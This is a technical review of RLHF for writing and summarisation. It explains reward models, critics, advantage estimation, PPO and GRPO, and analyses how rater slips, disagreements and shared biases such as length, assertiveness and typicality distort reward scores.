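# Reward-Model Bias, Rater Flaws and the Limits of Learned Critics in Training Language Models to Write and Summarise

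## How models are trained on human preferences, and what the critic does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of text. People compare drafts, a network learns to predict which draft they would choose, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the network scores its drafts higher. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a story is good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate examples. OpenAI then extended the method to requests of every kind in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*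 (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. About 46% of the prompts in its comparison data asked for open-ended generation, and another 4% asked for summaries.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and its data are noisier than the fine-tuning data.

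### One prompt, from the rater to the update

Suppose developers give the prompt "write a short story about a lighthouse" to a language model they have already fine-tuned to follow requests, and it writes two drafts. One is brief and ends when the lamp goes out. The other is longer, describes the weather at length and ends with a moral. A rater reads both and picks the longer one. The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it. Raters can also rank more than two drafts at once. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine for each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

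The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a finished text and returns a single score, which is higher for the kind of draft that raters preferred. In the last stage, which doesn't involve the raters, the language model writes a new lighthouse story, the reward model scores it at, say, 1.4, and the training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make the tokens of that story (words or pieces of words) more or less likely. The language model in this role is called the policy, meaning a source of probabilities for the next token. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage.

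The reward model stays frozen during each round of training, so its errors aren't corrected within that round. Between rounds, a team can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's drafts and fit a new reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes one such scheme, which retrains the reward model after each round on new samples mixed with 10% of the older data.

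The reward model also scores only finished texts. The lighthouse story gets a single score after its last token, with no separate scores for its opening line or turning point. This makes unfinished stories a problem. Lambert notes that a reward model gives unpredictable scores to text cut off by a length limit, so practitioners score only texts that reach a proper end and penalise the others.

One more term enters the reward. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as:

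total reward = reward-model score − β · log(policy's probability of the text ÷ starting model's probability)

The setting β controls the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT's developers used the penalty to reduce overoptimisation, which is training so hard on a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls.

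### Return, baseline and advantage

A score of 1.4 means little alone. If the policy's lighthouse stories usually score 0.9, this one deserves encouragement, and if they usually score 2.0 it does not. Three quantities express the comparison. The return is the total reward that a sampled text receives, usually the one score at its end. The baseline is the reward to expect, and the algorithm subtracts it from the return before updating the policy. What remains is the advantage:

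advantage = return − baseline

The policy's weights then move in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability of each token. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without a baseline, the updates would vary with the few stories the policy happened to produce. A baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far reduces this variation without changing the average direction of the update.

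### What the critic computes

A critic, or value function, is a network that supplies the baseline. It reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward the finished text will get. Researchers write the prediction as V(sₜ), where the state sₜ is the prompt plus every token before position t. Because the critic makes a new prediction at each token, the baseline can rise and fall within a text.

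In both OpenAI projects the critic began as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made it the same size as the policy but kept the two networks separate so that the critic's updates could not damage the policy early in training.

Training a critic is ordinary regression. After each batch of texts the optimiser reduces the squared gap between prediction and target:

critic loss = average over all tokens of (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

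Here Gₜ is the return from position t onwards. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that when only finished texts are scored, the critic's target is the same at every position, provided there is no drift penalty or discounting and the critic learns from observed rewards alone. Every token of the lighthouse story therefore has a target of 1.4. Other stories with the same opening will have different scores, so the critic's best prediction after that opening is the average score of the stories that share it.

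From these predictions the algorithm works out an advantage for each token. It starts with the one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The term rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero before the last token, ignoring the drift penalty. The discount factor γ (gamma) shrinks later rewards in other uses of reinforcement learning, but in RLHF nearly everyone sets it to 1, because the score applies to the whole text and there is no good reason to count early tokens for less. So before the last token, δₜ is the change in the critic's forecast when the policy adds one token. At the last token, it is the actual score minus the last forecast.

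Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the standard way of adding these errors up:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda) ranges from 0 to 1 and controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions. Suppose that the story is three tokens long and scores 1.4, and that γ is 1.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | One-step error δ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
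|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the second token, the choice of λ can reverse the direction of the update. The critic's forecast dropped after this token, so at λ = 0 the update makes it less likely. At λ = 1 the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the observed score minus the critic's forecast before the token (1.4 − 1.1). This is positive, so the update makes the token more likely.

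A low λ makes the updates steadier, but it introduces a systematic error whenever the critic is inaccurate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues call this error bias, in the statistical sense, which is unrelated to the biases of human raters. They considered it a worse problem than noise, because more samples average out noise but don't remove bias. At λ = 1, an inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

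For language models, the evidence leans towards high values of λ. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. They measured reward by the reward model's own score, so the result doesn't show whether the text got better. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default.

### PPO and its clipped update

Both OpenAI projects used advantages to update the policy through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy writes a batch of texts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes the advantages, then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Reusing a batch reduces the sampling needed, but each step moves the policy further from the version that wrote the texts, and an unrestrained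 update can ruin the policy.

PPO uses clipping to limit how far a batch can push each token's probability. It takes the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the text was written, and removes any gain from moving that ratio more than a set distance, typically 0.2, from 1. Suppose the policy gave "lantern" a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the story. PPO stops encouraging increases above 0.12 if the word has a positive advantage, or decreases below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. If the probability has moved the wrong way, such as falling when the advantage is positive, the full correction still applies.

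On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version had an average normalised score of 0.82, while the version with no restraint scored −0.39, partly because it did worse than an untrained policy on one task. Clipping seems to matter much less for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5% of the time on average and that switching it off did no harm, which they attributed to the policy starting from a strong, already trained model. Clipping only limits the size of a step and doesn't correct an advantage that has the wrong sign.

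### Replacing the critic with a group mean

A simpler way to estimate what a lighthouse story usually scores is to have the policy write several and average their scores. *DeepSeekMath* introduced this method as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped update but replaces the critic with the group average. If four stories score 1.4, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.8, so the best story has an advantage of 0.6 and the worst has −0.6. In its original form, GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.47 here, so the best story's advantage becomes roughly 1.27.

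REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, compares each text with the mean of the others. This gives the best story a baseline of 0.6 and an advantage of 0.8. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that, apart from the division by the standard deviation, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, (K − 1)/K for a group of K texts. Both methods give every token of a story the same advantage, even if its opening is good and its ending is clumsy.

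Many laboratories have made this change, in large part to save memory. PPO can require four models at once: the policy and the critic, which are both being trained, the reward model, and a frozen copy of the starting policy. The critic, which GRPO removes, is typically the same size as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Critics are also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* notes that only the last token receives a score, which makes it difficult to learn accurate predictions at every earlier token, and Lambert adds that researchers have not settled on good practice for training a critic from a language model. *DeepSeekMath* also argues that comparing each answer's score with the group mean suits reward models, which are themselves trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

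In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments on summaries, most of RLOO's lead over PPO seems to come from drawing several samples per prompt rather than from removing the critic. With GPT-4 standing in for human judges, RLOO models using four samples per prompt beat the original summaries 77.9% of the time, and PPO models 67.6%. A version that kept a learned baseline, set λ to 1 and dropped the clipping reached 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.7% of a critic-free method that used a moving average of past rewards. On dialogue, the gap between RLOO and PPO was far wider, 64.1% against 32.0% with one base model, but PPO's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, so it may have been poorly tuned.

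Sampling in groups takes more computation (*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 samples per question), and training has to wait for the slowest text in each group to finish. Venkatraman and colleagues found that an ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and fell slightly short of it on a program-reasoning task. These tasks have verifiable answers, so the results are weak evidence about training models to write stories.

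### The word "critic", and the problem of noisy rewards

"Critic" has two meanings in the literature. Venkatraman and colleagues use it to mean the value function, which is the older usage in reinforcement learning. Others use it for a model that reads a text or a series of actions and judges it. *CriticSearch* (2025), for instance, uses a "retrospective critic" to assign credit to the steps a search agent takes, and trains the agent with GRPO, which has no value function. From here on, "critic" means only the value function, the network that predicts, partway through a text, the reward the finished text will get.

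The reward model is separate from the critic, even when the critic started as a copy of it. Developers fit the reward model to human choices and then freeze it. The critic keeps changing along with the policy, using the reward model's scores as its training targets.

Some researchers think the critic does more than reduce the number of samples needed. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) call a strong value model "essential for absorbing unstable signals" and argue that it can correct noisy rewards before they reach the policy. This is plausible to a degree, because a prediction that draws on thousands of scored texts should fluctuate less than any single score. But Zhu and colleagues use "noise" to cover both random errors and a reward that favours long replies. Rater noise, meaning errors with no consistent direction, cancels out over many ratings. Collecting more ratings does not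 cancel rater bias, which is a shared tendency to favour some feature of a text beyond its worth.

Suppose the rater chose the longer lighthouse story because it was longer, and most raters would have done the same. The reward model learns to give longer stories higher scores. A critic that predicts those scores well will forecast a high reward for a story that is running long, and its prediction error will be low. In standard PPO the critic learns only from the reward model's scores, without access to the raters' choices or any other evidence of quality. How much of the error in human ratings can it remove?

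## What raters disagree about and what biases they share

A rater can make a mistake, such as skimming a draft or clicking the wrong button. Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong, because they want different things from a story. And raters can share a bias, such as a preference for longer text. The dataset doesn't record which of these cases applies.

Suppose that most people who read carefully would prefer the brief lighthouse story to the long one. The table gives the chance, under invented assumptions, that a majority of raters picks the brief story, for one rating and for 101. In the slips case, every careful reader would choose the brief story, but each rater has a 20% chance of picking the long one by mistake. In the taste case, nobody makes mistakes, and 60% of readers prefer the brief story while the rest prefer the long one. The shared bias case has the same readers,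 but a third of those who would otherwise choose the brief story pick the long one just because it is longer.

| What affects the ratings | One rating | 101 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Differences of taste | 60% | 98% |
| Differences of taste plus a shared bias | 40% | 2% |

Adding a hundred ratings almost eliminates the effect of slips. It also shows which story most readers prefer, but a majority vote discards the opinion of the 40% who prefer the other one. With the shared bias, adding ratings makes the result less accurate, because a single rating favours the right story 40% of the time, while the majority of 101 ratings almost always favours the wrong one, by a margin that looks convincing.

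### How often raters agree

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that their hired raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which is not far above the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed among themselves only 73% of the time on summaries from one of their models. The rate depended heavily on the pair. It was about 65% for the least proficient raters choosing between two samples from the same trained model, and about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs.

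Taking the majority of three ratings raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one rating per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

Agreement rates like these don't show whether raters disagree because of slips or taste. Two raters will agree about 72% of the time if each has a one-in-six chance of slipping, or if nobody slips and one reader in six prefers the other summary. A better clue is that agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can bring up a detail that someone missed, which would suggest that many disagreements about summaries were slips. But it can also make people give way, so the rise may not come only from corrected slips.

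Later figures are similar. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, puts the usual range of agreement between raters at 60–75% and reports 74% for a dataset of 21,680 conversations, nearly all in Chinese, that covers role play, small talk, factual questions and text creation. To try to raise agreement on text creation, Quan randomly split 200 pairs of texts into two groups. Three raters compared the pairs in the first group directly. For the second group, they first scored five qualities (fit to the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall verdict. The raters agreed clearly more on each quality than on the direct comparisons, and they also agreed more on the overall verdict.

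Scoring qualities first may well reduce slips, since it makes raters check a text's logic as well as its surface. It could also work by making everyone weigh the same five things, whether or not readers care about them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how UCLA researchers focused so hard on getting raters to agree about television violence that they ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll think researchers should remove disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear instructions, but keep disagreement that comes from people's own experience and beliefs. They classify deciding what makes a good meeting summary as a subjective task.

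Raters also do not judge each quality entirely independently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten types of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As a check, they included some texts that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression that affects their other answers. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect agreement, was 0.94 on whether a text refused the request but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors, which take more effort to check.

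Expert readers can apparently agree closely when they rank prose and poetry. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites Teresa Amabile's 1982 work on consensual assessment for this finding. In that method, people who know a field judge creative work independently. Their agreement is evidence that judgements of creative writing aren't arbitrary. Crowdworkers may not rate model drafts as consistently, because two samples from one model are probably harder to tell apart than pieces by different writers. Experts may also agree partly because they learned the same tastes, so they could still share a bias.

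### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreements between raters in two datasets with several ratings per pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four raters per pair said which response they preferred and how strongly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters per pair scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Most of the prompts come from real users. The earlier public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back.

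Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, sorted into four groups. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

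| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
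| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters split over which answer was better. Aesthetic taste matters most for creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". The errors group includes differences of judgement as well as slips, since two raters can notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

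Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than rater error. They find that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Their conclusion is probably right, but the percentage is less reliable than it looks. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a stylistic reason for a disagreement that was really a rater's mistake. A comparison with pairs on which the raters agreed would help to show how often this happens. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other). The strong preferences on both sides are more persuasive evidence. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, which inattention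 alone would not often produce.

Votes by ordinary users show a similar pattern. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They kept only creative or everyday prompts that don't require technical accuracy, and creative writing was the largest topic. Users picked a winner 78.8% of the time, but when two annotators reread 50 of these comparisons, they found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. The share of such prompts with two acceptable answers is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers had already dropped votes in which users rated both answers bad.

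Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that might lead someone to prefer each answer. If users shared a standard, the criteria that favoured winning answers should differ from those that favoured losing ones. The researchers sorted the criteria into two clusters by meaning, and the clusters matched the division between winning and losing answers no better than chance. Some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity. This is evidence against a single standard for subjective prompts, but the criteria are a model's guesses, and a modest lean, such as 55% of users preferring the longer answer, would hardly affect the result.

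### Length

Raters share some modest biases, and a preference for longer texts is easy to find. Fein and colleagues paired stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. The preferred story was longer in 65.25% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest length bias in its own preference data. The size of the bias also varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that judge text, human raters favoured longer responses most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

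Extra length is sometimes worth having because a longer summary can cover more of the original post, so preferring it isn't always a bias. People reasonably differ about how to trade coverage against brevity. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones, but length explained only some of people's preference for the models' summaries, and not most of it. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them by about 5 percentage points, and people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

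*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate raters' bias towards longer text. Its developers generated texts at several levels of quality, and the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Human raters chose the better text only 66.9% of the time, so they were not simply picking the longer one. The developers then brought back 12 raters for 300 more judgements, replacing the weaker text with a new, lengthened output. They caution that even this doesn't separate length from substance, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating a text can change its quality in other ways.

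Raters can favour length on average even when many of them prefer brevity, as the necklace example suggests. A correction that subtracts the same amount per word for everyone would remove the average preference for length without satisfying either those who like longer text or those who like shorter text.

### Agreement and assertive tone

Raters also tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Sharma and colleagues found this in existing preference data, according to the review in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026). The bias depends on how the response relates to the prompt, so it presumably matters little for a story about a lighthouse. It would matter more for an essay on a political question, or for a summary requested by someone who has already given an opinion of the article.

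Assertive tone makes raters miss errors. In a second experiment, covering 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

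Crowdworkers missed factual errors and misrepresentations of the source, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers' checks found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. This matters for summaries because a reader who hasn't studied the original has little besides the tone to judge them by.

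Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation with assertiveness doesn't establish the direction of cause, since people may perceive good answers as assertive because they are good. The comparison with checked errors is stronger evidence of bias because it uses an independent measure of the truth, which doesn't exist for judgments such as whether a story is moving.

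### Familiarity

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and psychologists have found that they also judge it to be truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting lean in preference data typicality bias. To measure it, they need a number for how typical a text is. They use the probability that a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, gives to the response. Their model of a rater's score is:

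score = true quality + α · log(base model's probability of the text given the prompt) + ε

The multiple α (alpha) sets the strength of the bias. When α is positive, raters favour the more typical of two equally good texts, and when it is zero, typicality makes no difference. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to the same prompt.

The researchers estimated α on HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses had the same correctness score, and tested whether raters scored the more probable response as more helpful. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one text to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and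 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

If α is 0.57 and one of two equally correct responses has an average log-probability per token that is 0.5 higher, its score is 0.285 higher and a rater would prefer it about 57% of the time. Across the dataset, a response's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

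The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula as the multiple for a whole story. It is based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every token added.

The same tendency appears in other data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked four more preference datasets, including the Reddit summaries from 2020, with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one under these models 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 rated one of the datasets, so not all of this evidence is about people.

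The lean towards predictable responses may be partly justified, because responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation, and the more predictable one may be easier to follow. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) note in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that quality falls at both ends of the probability range. The estimate of α therefore probably includes some preference for clear writing as well as any bias towards conventional text.

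Raters' bias toward typical text should matter most when several texts are equally good, which is common in fiction. If two lighthouse stories are equally good, raters will prefer the more typical one more often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more preference data doesn't remove this effect, since even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would preserve it.

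### A hypothesis about the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material changes what raters reward, which would be another source of shared bias. They have no measurements of this yet. Strained raters might come to favour responses that immediately validate a person's feelings and delay advice. The hypothesis is about changes in the same rater over time, rather than lasting differences between raters.

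Their arithmetic shows why such a shift would survive averaging:

observed preference = ordinary preference + f · δ

Here f is the fraction of ratings made in the altered state, and δ (delta) is how far that state moves the preference. For example, if 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the preference for a validating response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the 53% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the 3-point shift.

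Shared working conditions would also make random errors cancel more slowly. If 200 raters work under the same conditions and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as ten independent raters. A workforce of 1,000, made up of five such groups, would provide about as much as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The same calculation would apply to raters who share an employer's rulebook and never see anything distressing.

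The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have seen violent and abusive material with little support. There is much less public evidence about people who compare model responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that raters will prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing content, but only companies with records of individual raters could test this. Another is that the effect on models will be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for neutral requests, so an ordinary news summary should show little of it.

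Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and measure features such as how early a response offers validation. It would test whether the measurements are reliable and vary as expected between types of prompt. It couldn't test the effect of strain on raters, partly because GPT-4o rather than people rated the newly generated comparisons for Tulu's preference training. The researchers would need records of individual raters to test that, or a controlled experiment that varies people's working conditions.

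## How the reward model turns ratings into scores

A rater's choice between two lighthouse stories shows which one the rater preferred, but not by how much. The training algorithm needs a number for every story the policy writes. To produce these numbers, developers assume that each text has a hidden score and that raters choose the higher-scoring text more often when the gap between the scores is wider. They then adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

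### The Bradley–Terry probability and loss

The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption exact. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two texts written for the same prompt, then:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss for each comparison is:

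loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen text scores 3 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05 and the weights hardly change. If it scores 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05.

Suppose many raters compare two stories and a share q choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is chosen equals q, which happens when the gap between the scores is log(q ÷ (1 − q)). If 90% choose A, the fitted gap is 2.20. For a single pair, the story that most raters chose therefore gets the higher score, as *Differential Voting* (2026) notes.

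Most pairs in real datasets have only one rating, so the reward model has to average ratings across similar pairs. A change in the weights that raises one story's score also raises the scores of similar stories, so one rater's better judgement can offset another's mistake.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every lighthouse story would leave the loss unchanged, so the comparisons fix the scores for a prompt only up to a constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters never compare a lighthouse story with a summary of a news article, so a score of 1.4 for both doesn't mean that they are equally good.

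### What flipped labels do to the scores

Suppose 90% of readers truly prefer the brief story, and slips flip 20% of the labels at random. The brief story now wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The order survives, but the margin is less than half of what it was. More generally, flipping a fraction f of labels at random changes the true share p as follows:

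observed share = 0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (p − 0.5)

The majority stays on the same side as long as f is below one half. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a close parallel, in which doubling the randomness of simulated raters has the same effect as halving every difference in quality. Raters who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would then do so only 75% of the time.

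Now suppose all the flips favour the longer story, as with the shared bias described earlier. The table compares the two kinds of error when each changes 20% of all labels.

| Readers who truly prefer the brief story | True gap | Fitted gap, random flips | Fitted gap, flips towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.41 |

The two kinds of error do about the same damage when one story is clearly better. But when the stories are close in quality, errors that favour length reverse their order, giving the longer story the higher score. Close pairs are common in RLHF because both drafts often come from the same model.

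Misclicks also differ from a preference for length because nothing in a text shows that its rater misclicked, so the network has no pattern to apply to other texts. Length is visible in every text, and a network that has learned to reward it will do so even for stories that no rater saw. Some researchers now model flipped preferences explicitly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates random flips, feature-dependent flips and flips of clear-cut pairs separately.

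### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy at picking the text that raters had chosen. Their predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, as the formula above implies.

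The lower end of that range is worse than it sounds, because guessing gives 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 55% keeps 79% of its accuracy and loses three quarters of its advantage over a coin toss. Most of the results were above 90%, though, so the general finding of robustness stands. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline when it replaced labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all of them. (A random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels flips only about a quarter.)

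Wrong labels can shrink a reward model's margins considerably with little loss of accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on about 161,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic, and flipped up to half of the labels. The smaller model's average margin between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice.

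It also matters which labels are wrong. In two further tests, Wu flipped 30% of the labels. Flipping those for the pairs with the widest margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping those for the pairs with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. The second test is an extreme case, because real raters don't get every close pair wrong, but their errors are probably concentrated in such pairs.

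Wu's most useful result for writing is that flipping 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, even though the flips were unrelated to length. A likely explanation is that noisy labels make subtle signs of quality hard to learn, while length remains easy, so the network relies more on length as the labels get worse. If so, random mistakes by raters can increase a systematic error in the scores.

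Disagreement between raters has more mixed effects. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summary comparisons. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a spread of levels, and one was random. In one low-agreement pair, 11 raters chose each summary. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlation for the most accurate version of each model.

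| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The low-agreement set did worst on every measure except that it came close to the spread set on consistency. This is expected, because a pair that splits raters evenly has a fitted gap of zero and contains almost no information about which text is better. But the pairs everyone agreed on weren't the best training data either. The texts in those pairs may differ in obvious ways, such as a misstated fact, and so help the model little in learning to judge whether a summary is well organised. With only 2,000 pairs per set, the small differences in the table may not be reliable.

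### One score for a divided audience

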